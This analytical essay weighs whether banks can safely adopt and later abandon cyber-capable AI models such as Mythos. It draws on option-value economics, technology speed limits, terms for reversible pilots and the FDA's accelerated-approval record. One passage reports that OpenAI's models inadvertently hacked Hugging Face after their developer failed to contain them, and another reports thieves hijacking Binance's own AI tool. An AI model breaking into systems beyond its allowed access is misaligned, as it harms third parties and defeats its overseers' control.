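The effect on human skills will probably take longer to appear. In *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), Mark McCreary, who heads AI and information security at the law firm Fox Rothschild, predicts that AI will automate much of the simpler work that junior analysts do now. He expects this to free people for decisions that need more judgement. But analysts learn to make those decisions partly by doing the simpler work. A bank that stops hiring juniors could run short of experienced staff in ten years, even if it dismisses no one. Eight months after Mythos Preview's launch, experienced staff have had little time to lose their skills. The best evidence of growing dependence would be the number of banks that have cut security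 posts or cancelled their older scanning tools since April.

Having two suppliers protects a bank less than it seems to. During the June suspension, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved (Fortune, 2026). A German bank with contracts at both companies could therefore have had no access to the newest model from either. It could still have used older models, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. No government can recall an open-weight model once people have copies, which makes it the most reliable option for defenders who need a fallback, but also for attackers.

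The law may make it hard to stop using these models even before any skills are lost. Kutler and Weldon write that banks will have to determine whether they need Mythos or a similar product to meet their legal duty of care. A court following the *T.J. Hooper* ruling could treat using a model as the standard if some banks had used one to find the flaw that let hackers into another bank. But that case concerned a cheap radio that gave its owner usable warnings. A cyber-capable model costs far more to run, and its warnings are useful only to a bank with enough staff to check them and fix the flaws.

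### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The number of software flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites this count by the security company VulnCheck and a recount that found 17,049 flaws in October, nearly four times as many as in October 2025. *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* (Ward, 2026) reports that the busiest week began on 12 October, with 5,461 new flaws.

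A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI, but the public records don't identify which flaws AI found. The recount also showed that the number of flaws flagged for urgent repair had not grown much. This could mean that the models mostly find flaws that criminals would never use, or that criminals have not used them yet. The first explanation would make the models less useful to defenders than the totals suggest.

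Large software companies are fixing far more flaws than before. Microsoft's monthly update fixed more than 600 in July, a record at the time (Axios, *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026). In October it fixed about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, 2026). Open-source maintainers have not kept pace, as Glasswing's public ledger showed.

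Even when a patch exists, customers have to install it. Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber adviser, told a conference that "we suck at patching" (Cybersecurity Dive). He thought Google and other large companies might keep up with the vulnerabilities AI finds but doubted that everyone else could.

Defenders also have less time. According to VulnCheck figures that Lichtenberg cites, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first use by attackers was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 the year before. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that when attackers used publicly released exploit code, 88% of the exploitation came within 48 hours of the code's release. Both findings can be true because exploit code can appear long after the flaw becomes public.

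Independent evaluations have mostly tested what the models can do. The British AI Security Institute measured Mythos Preview's skill at attack, and its American counterpart tested Fable 5's filters and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. To learn whether the models make their users safer, researchers would have to compare break-ins at organisations that use them with those at similar organisations that don't. This would be difficult because the early users were large companies with unusually good security staff. Repairs such as the 271 in Firefox are good evidence that the models can remove weaknesses, but they don't show how many attacks this prevented.

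### Which harms came from the models?

Attackers were using AI by the spring. In June, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that a North Korean group had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits, and had built a larger arsenal than it could practically have managed without AI. Another attacker had used several AI agents to search for flaws and confirm them. Defenders' use of Mythos did not cause these attacks, and giving it up would not have stopped them.

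In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. The harm came from a developer's failure to contain its models, so it would count against cyber-capable models even if no criminal ever used one.

The October emergency over PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, began when researchers working on defence used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws. PHP's developers rushed out repairs on 21 October (The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites for fear of attack (TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Five days after the repairs, SC Media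 UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. The researchers' use of the models led to the emergency, but the flaws would have been more dangerous if criminals had found them first.

Later that month, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation found the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal points out that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft is therefore evidence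 about the danger of connecting AI tools to valuable systems. It is weaker evidence about models that find software flaws, because thieves could hijack any tool with enough access. However, banks that connect Mythos to their systems take on the same kind of risk.

Several large American systems failed within six days in November. Three anonymous sources told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had blamed the failures on rushed repairs of flaws that AI had found. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the report unproven because it conflicted with official explanations. Microsoft traced its outage, which lasted nearly 24 hours, to a bug in an update from July. The government did not mention AI in its explanation of the halt to all flights, which led to more than 9,100 cancellations and happened while, by the government's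 account, a contractor was replacing copper wiring with fibre.

The link is better supported for banks. On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent banking glitches to security patching with AI in real time (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan knows the bank's systems, but blaming outages on too much caution also flatters the bank. If he is right, defenders' adoption of AI caused these outages. They were brief, and Moynihan assured customers that their money was safe.

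A slower harm could still be hidden. If many companies use the same model to write patches and it makes the same subtle mistake in each company's code, they will all have the same undiscovered flaw. Eight months of use provide little evidence about whether this has happened.

### An opponent with the same tools

A defender that gives up cyber-capable models may face attackers who keep theirs. By contrast, when a bank refused to buy credit derivatives, its rivals could take its customers, but they couldn't use derivatives to rob it. A police force doesn't become easier to attack because the next county has cameras, and a company that kept its own servers after its competitors moved to the cloud was about as safe as before.

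This also changes what an agreement could achieve. The ten hypothetical banks that copied one another's lending program would nearly all have gained if a supervisor had ordered them to drop it together. If a supervisor ordered every bank to drop Mythos, criminals would not obey, and the banks could all be worse off. An effective agreement would have to include model developers in both China and America, and it could not remove the open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

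In other respects, cyber-capable models are easier to stop using than credit derivatives or the cloud. Credit derivatives left banks with contracts that lasted for years, and companies that wanted to leave the cloud would need engineers to rewrite their applications. A bank that stops using Mythos keeps the repairs it has made and can cancel future scans.

### Can one defender stop alone?

The case against unilaterally stopping the use of cyber-capable models assumes that attackers will soon have similar models whatever defenders do, and that these will make their attacks more likely to succeed. It also assumes that defenders with models can repair flaws before attackers find them, and that no other protection is as good.

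The evidence for the premise about attackers includes Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If the signatories of the open letter were right that Mythos was not uniquely good, OpenAI had nearly caught up before the forecast. The signatories also thought that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. Kutler and Weldon mention that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was said to rival Fable 5 by early July, but they don't cite a test of its ability to find flaws. Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 is little help, because even Haiku passed the test it used.

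The forecast period began only in December, so the prediction can't have failed yet, and one or two strong rivals would not be "many". A fairer check would be to give the best open-weight model the same tests that the AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview. Companies that sell these models also have a reason to predict that attackers will soon have them. In August, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. Even so, the premise is probably true, because several companies are building such models and attackers already use weaker ones.

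The "whatever defenders do" part of the claim is less well supported. When a developer opens its model to thousands of customers, attackers have more accounts to steal and more chances to get past its filters. One bank's decision to stop using the model would barely affect this, but a decision about whether to release a model to everyone could. The argument is therefore much stronger as advice to a single bank than as a reason for wide release.

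Whether models help defenders more than attackers depends on repairs. If m serious flaws are open and an attacker has a probability q of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. The bank in the earlier example had 100 serious flaws, and an attacker with a model had a 10% chance of finding each. Suppose an attacker without a model has a 0.5% chance of finding each flaw, and the bank's new code adds 20 serious flaws a year, which the bank can find only with a model.

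| Situation | Open flaws | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side has a model | 100 | 39% |
| Only the attacker has one | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| Both have one, and the bank repairs 45 flaws | 55 | 99.7% |
| Both have one, and the bank repairs 90 | 10 | 65% |
| The bank repairs 90, then loses its model for 19 days | 11 | 69% |
| The bank repairs 90, then loses its model for a year | 30 | 96% |

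A bank that repairs only 45 of the 100 flaws gets almost nothing from its model, so it could stop using it without adding much to its risk. A bank that repairs 90 would lose a great deal by stopping for a year but very little by stopping for 19 days, which is another reason the June suspension was a poor test. Even the bank that repairs 90 is worse off than before either side had a model, when its risk was 39%. It would have to repair at least 96 to get back to that level.

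The weakest premise is that no other protection is as good as using the models. Kutler and Weldon quote McCreary's advice to invest in basic measures, such as stronger logins and dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest. A bank can also concentrate on the flaws that matter most. An analyst quoted by Cybersecurity Dive wants security chiefs to persuade their bosses that some flaws can be left unpatched permanently. Software suppliers that use the models can also protect a bank that doesn't, though they can't repair programs the bank wrote itself.

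Suppose the bank has no model but uses these basic measures to cut the attacker's chance of exploiting each flaw from 10% to 1%. With all 100 flaws still open, the attacker's overall chance is 63%, about the same as if the bank had used a model to repair 90 of them. If the bank does both, the chance falls to about 10%. If it then lost its model for a year, the chance would rise to 26%, which is still lower than before either side had a model.

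## When is early adoption worth it, and what keeps a way back open?

The easier a technology is to drop, the less an adopter risks by starting early. Two papers explain how to quantify this. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the development of wild land whose future value is still unknown. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The government can still build the road next year if it waits, but it can't get the forest back once the road is built.

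### What an exit is worth

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 80 in the second period. After the first period, everyone learns whether it is harmful, even if nobody has used it.

| Choice | Total if safe (80%) | Total if harmful (20%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt now with no way back | 20 | −60 | 4 |
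| Wait, then adopt only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Adopt now and leave free of charge if harmful | 20 | 10 | 18 |

Adopting with no way back is better than never adopting, but waiting is twice as good as adopting now. A planner can miss this by treating a 20% chance of losing 80 as a certain loss of 16. The technology then seems to gain 10 in the first period and lose 6 in the second, so adopting now seems to be worth 4 and waiting nothing. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. It leaves out the value of being able to act on what the planner will learn, which is 8 in this example and which economists call option value.

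Adopting early with a free exit is worth even more than waiting, because the adopter also collects the first period's benefit. If leaving costs c, the adopter pays it in one case out of five, so early adoption is worth 18 − 0.2c. This is better than waiting if c is below 50. If c is between 50 and 70, an adopter that discovers the harm should leave, but it would have done better to wait. If c is above 70, leaving costs more than staying.

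Waiting can itself cause losses. If a bank without a cyber-capable model would lose 5 to attackers in the first period, waiting is worth only 3, and even irreversible adoption is better. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the general rule in favour of waiting holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to consume less in one period in order to consume more in another.

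### Does evidence come with time or with use?

The example assumed that the planner would learn whether the technology is harmful without adopting it. Suppose instead that only use reveals the harm. A planner who waits then knows no more in the second period than in the first, and would lose 6 on average by adopting then, so waiting is worth 0. Irreversible adoption is still worth 4, which now makes it better than waiting, and adoption with a free exit is still worth 18.

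Economists who model the adoption of technologies with uncertain harms disagree about how people learn whether a technology is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn as time passes, however few of them use the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster strikes at a random date, and some of the sectors using it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster is a little evidence that the technology is safe. In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%, and if it is harmful, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is harmful falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster and 3% after forty.

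A sector should adopt when

gain this year > (chance of a disaster this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss from being stuck)

Over time, the gain grows and the chance of a disaster falls, so sectors adopt one after another, starting with those where the harm would be smallest. In the example, the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. Half of the sectors using the new technology when disaster strikes can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. With these values, the formula predicts that about 3% of sectors adopt within 20 years, 29% within 30, and all of them after a little over 40.

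Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year. Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when misused, and a short delay sacrifices little when the benefits keep growing. When the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, they find that faster progress calls for faster adoption.

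The slow start depends heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it were 50% better from the beginning, about 12% of sectors would adopt it immediately under the formula with 2.6% growth.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does 40 of harm in each period. Adoption loses 2 per period on average, so without learning nobody should adopt. But if everyone adopts in the first period, they find out whether the technology is harmful. They lose 2 on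 average in that period, then keep the technology in the second only if it is safe, which gains 7 on average. Adopting in the first period is therefore worth 5 on average over the two periods.

This calculation holds only if adopters can abandon the technology without loss. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can lead a pessimistic one to start sooner.

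The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman call their assumption a simplification and accept that adoption in a few sectors might help people learn. Gans accepts that lab learning works when lab conditions resemble those outside, as with medicines and building codes, but thinks it can miss effects that depend on how people respond. One product can cause both harms that a lab test would reveal and harms that appear only in use. The invented bank could have tested its program on loans from the last recession without lending any money. But if applicants learn which answers the program rewards, the bank will discover this only by using the program.

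When people must use a technology to discover its harm, a small trial helps only if it is likely to reveal that harm. In the first example, suppose a tenth of all sites adopt irreversibly and the rest wait for the result. If the trial is certain to reveal any harm, this plan is worth 7.6, nearly as much as waiting was when the truth emerged by itself. If the trial has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm, as Gans's model assumes, finding none lowers the chance of harm only from 20% to 18%. Expanding would still lose money on average, so the plan is worth only 0.4. Testing the technology in bad conditions can therefore be worth far more than adding sites.

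### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by time and learning by use in one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology, and the decision can't be undone. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and wants to expand further than society would like, because it ignores some of the harm or keeps an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or how much it wants to expand.

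In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator's best policy in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's growth in each period that changes as the regulator learns more. If a company that is keen to expand stays below the cap, it has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for, so the regulator should let it go slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, under their conditions, this is the only one of the policies that are best in the worst case that a regulator would still want to follow later. That matters because officials often find it hard to withdraw an approval once companies have invested.

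The earlier paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats development as irreversible because "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to". The research on tacit knowledge in weapons design suggests that this claim is too strong. An industry can also stop using a technology it still knows how to build, so a real regulator may have more room to correct a mistake than either model allows.

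The rule of three is a simple way to set such a cap. After n organisation-years without an incident, the risk could be as high as 3/n a year for each organisation. If a supervisor wants no more than three incidents in the coming year, even at that upper bound, it can allow up to n organisations to use the technology. Starting with 50 users, the supervisor could allow 50 in the second year, 100 in the third, 200 in the fourth and 400 in the fifth, as long as no incidents occur. But if all the users depend on one supplier's software, a year without incidents provides much less independent evidence, and the supervisor should raise the cap far more slowly.

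### Terms for a reversible pilot

A host can agree to terms that make a pilot easier to stop. Each term has a drawback, which often falls on people who don't benefit from it.

| Term | What it achieves | Who mainly pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success and stopping criteria fixed beforehand | A bad result can't pass for a good one | The host, which gives up some control over the announcement |
| Independent evaluation | Outsiders have a reason to believe the result | The host or supplier, or taxpayers if a regulator does it |
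| Limits on scale until set evidence arrives | A hidden fault does less damage | The supplier, and people who would have benefited sooner |
| A fallback that works and that staff test | The adopter can leave | The adopter, every year |
| Incident reporting | Other users learn from one user's failure | The organisation that reports, through embarrassment and legal risk |
| Approval that expires | Stopping doesn't require a new decision | The supplier, through uncertainty, and the regulator, through repeated reviews |

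Yeung and Li would require fixed criteria for police trials. Without such criteria, the host of a pilot can choose its best month as evidence. If a useless program has a 5% chance of looking impressive in any one month, it has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in six months.

Paying for an outside evaluation does not guarantee that it will be independent. The firms that assessed Microsoft's GCC High worked for Microsoft and reportedly expressed their doubts only in private. A regulator or an industry fund could instead choose the evaluator and bill the supplier.

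Poor reporting can make a pilot look much safer than it is. After 400 organisation-weeks without an incident, the upper bound on the risk was 0.75% a week, or about 32% a year. If organisations report only one incident in five, the upper bound rises to 3.75% a week, or about 86% a year.

The fallback is the term adopters are most likely to neglect. In the earlier example, going back to loan officers was worth £8 million to a bank whose program had proved faulty. Going back would cost £10 million if the bank had dismissed all its officers, so it would keep the faulty program. If it had kept half of them, going back would cost £4 million, leaving the bank £4 million better off. Keeping half costs £500,000 a year, which pays if the chance of needing to leave is above 12.5% a year. But the faulty program also harms sound businesses by refusing them loans. Including that harm, going back is worth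 £12 million, and keeping half the officers is worthwhile if the chance is above about 6%. If the true chance is 10%, the bank will let the officers go, even though keeping them would be better for the bank and the businesses combined.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) derives a general version of this result. If AI assistance erodes human ability and adopters value that ability less than society does, adopters use more assistance than is best for society. A supervisor that wants a fallback may therefore have to require it or help pay for it. The exit plans that European banks must keep are a start, but they mainly cover leaving a supplier rather than doing without its technology.

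A fallback also needs regular use. The bank could send one loan application in twenty, chosen at random, to its officers instead of the program. This would keep the officers in practice and let the bank keep comparing the two methods.

### Thirty years of accelerated drug approval

The United States has tested several of these terms on medicines. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to some treatments for serious conditions before proof that they help patients live longer or better. The company needs to show only an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. The FDA created the pathway in response to AIDS, an emergency that Croy gave as a reason for accepting less flexibility.

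Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), who worked for the drug company Amgen and defend the programme, give the most complete count in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed cancer drugs until August 2024. Both count indications, the specific uses for which the FDA approves a drug. HealthDay's *AACR* reports a study of cancer indications approved between 2013 and 2017, a smaller group with longer follow-up.

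| Source | Indications | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | 278, all diseases | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 167, cancer | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| HealthDay | 46, cancer | 63% | 22% | 15% |

Conversion to full approval does not always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or better. According to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024), only 43% of the 46 indications had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years, so the FDA must have converted at least nine of them without such evidence. The study behind this figure, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff), defines benefit as longer survival or better quality of life. The FDA can also accept other measures, such as how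 long a cancer takes to grow. A follow-up trial is therefore a weak safeguard if it repeats the kind of measurement that justified the early approval.

Early access has nevertheless helped many patients. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients who received cancer drugs approved in this way between 2012 and 2020 gained about 76,000 years of life. The estimated extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Three of the 90 approved uses accounted for 68% of the gain. About 45% of the patients received drugs for uses with a proven survival benefit, and 17% received drugs for uses that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Waiting for proof would have kept that 17% from receiving those drugs, but it would also have delayed the three uses that produced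 most of the gain.

### How long withdrawal takes

Withdrawals seem to have become faster, though the most recent figure exaggerates the improvement. Beakes-Read and colleagues report that, among drugs that were later withdrawn, the median time to withdrawal was 10.4 years for those approved between 1992 and 2001, 9.7 years for those approved from 2002 to 2011, and 3.5 years for those approved from 2012 to 2021. The count stopped at the end of 2021, so a drug approved in 2015 could be included only if it was withdrawn within seven years.

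Starting a drug's confirmatory trial early probably allows the drug to be withdrawn sooner. Tibau and colleagues found that withdrawals took a median of 3.8 years when the trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years when it was not. The comparison rests on only 31 withdrawals, and the times varied widely. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* also links an early start with faster completion. One reason is that fewer patients join a trial once they can get the drug without it, so general adoption can slow the research meant to justify it.

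In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were past the trials' original completion dates (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). That December, Congress passed a reform that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval. Companies now have to report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also created a faster withdrawal procedure. A company can still meet officials and appeal in writing, and the FDA must invite public comments, respond to them and, if the company asks, consult outside advisers (Troutman, a law firm, 2024).

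Companies have contested only three withdrawals. Before the reform, the FDA took 11 months to withdraw approval of Avastin for breast cancer and 30 months for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Under the new procedure, it withdrew the cancer drug Pepaxto in seven months. One case is not enough to show how much the reform helped. The dispute was usually a small part of the delay, because most of the years before a withdrawal were spent running trials and deciding what to do about the results.

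The FDA had also begun to act before Congress did. In 2021 it held a public meeting on six cancer indications whose trials had failed to confirm a benefit. Later that year, companies voluntarily withdrew four approvals with the same problem, though not necessarily from those six. This suggests a regulator's willingness to use its existing powers can matter as much as gaining new ones.

The stricter rules are difficult for companies that can't easily start a confirmatory trial before approval. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which developed a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, had planned to pay for its trial by selling a voucher that it would receive on approval. The FDA allows exceptions, but each one brings back some of the risk that the rules were meant to reduce.

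### When patients want to keep the drug

Even a regulator with clear legal power can find an approval hard to reverse. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal, but the FDA gave the therapy full approval for patients who could still walk and accelerated approval for others. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop shipping it. Patients and parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA again allowed its use in those who could walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that the agency had bypassed its usual withdrawal process, which would have given patients and doctors time to comment and prepare.

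A deadline for confirmatory results has little effect if the approval continues after the company misses it. Sarepta's earlier drug Exondys 51 was supposed to raise levels of a missing muscle protein. Key FDA staff thought levels would need to reach at least 10% of normal to make a benefit reasonably likely, but in trials they reached less than 1%. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016, and it has stayed on the market even though Sarepta failed to produce confirmatory results by the deadline.

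The FDA also wants to keep its discretion. Government inspectors found problems with the approval of three of 24 drugs and recommended that the agency define when its accelerated approval council must give advice. The FDA disagreed, and HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* lists the recommendation as closed without action in May 2026.

Drugs are in some ways an easy case for reversal. The FDA can stop sales of a drug nationwide, and doctors who give up a new drug usually still know how to use the older ones. A banking supervisor can order banks to stop using lending software, but it can't immediately restore the loan officers the software replaced.

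### Do expiry dates end anything?

An accelerated approval continues until the company gives it up or the FDA acts. A sunset clause reverses this default by ending a permission on a set date unless somebody renews it. Some American laws have expired this way, but renewal can also become routine. In 1994, Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. In 2001, Congress set an expiry date for sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020.

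These cases suggest that an expiry date gives an advantage to whoever can block a renewal, though they don't show how often sunset clauses end anything, and legislators differ from regulators who approve products. An expiry date helps end a permission when the technology's supporters have lost their influence, but it helps much less when the permission has created a group that depends on it. Canada's securities regulators, for example, have amended the waiver for the investment platform AngelList three times instead of ending it.

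A short expiry date can also end useful permissions. Half of the drugs that moved from accelerated to full approval by the end of 2021 took more than 3.2 years to do so. If every accelerated approval had expired after 3.2 years without renewal, those drugs would have left the market before their benefits were confirmed.

An approval could instead expire when the confirmatory results are due, and the regulator could extend it only by publishing its reasons and a new date. The FDA would then have had to make a new decision on Exondys 51 when the drug's deadline passed. It might well have renewed the approval, since it had already overruled its own staff once, but it would have had to defend that choice in public.
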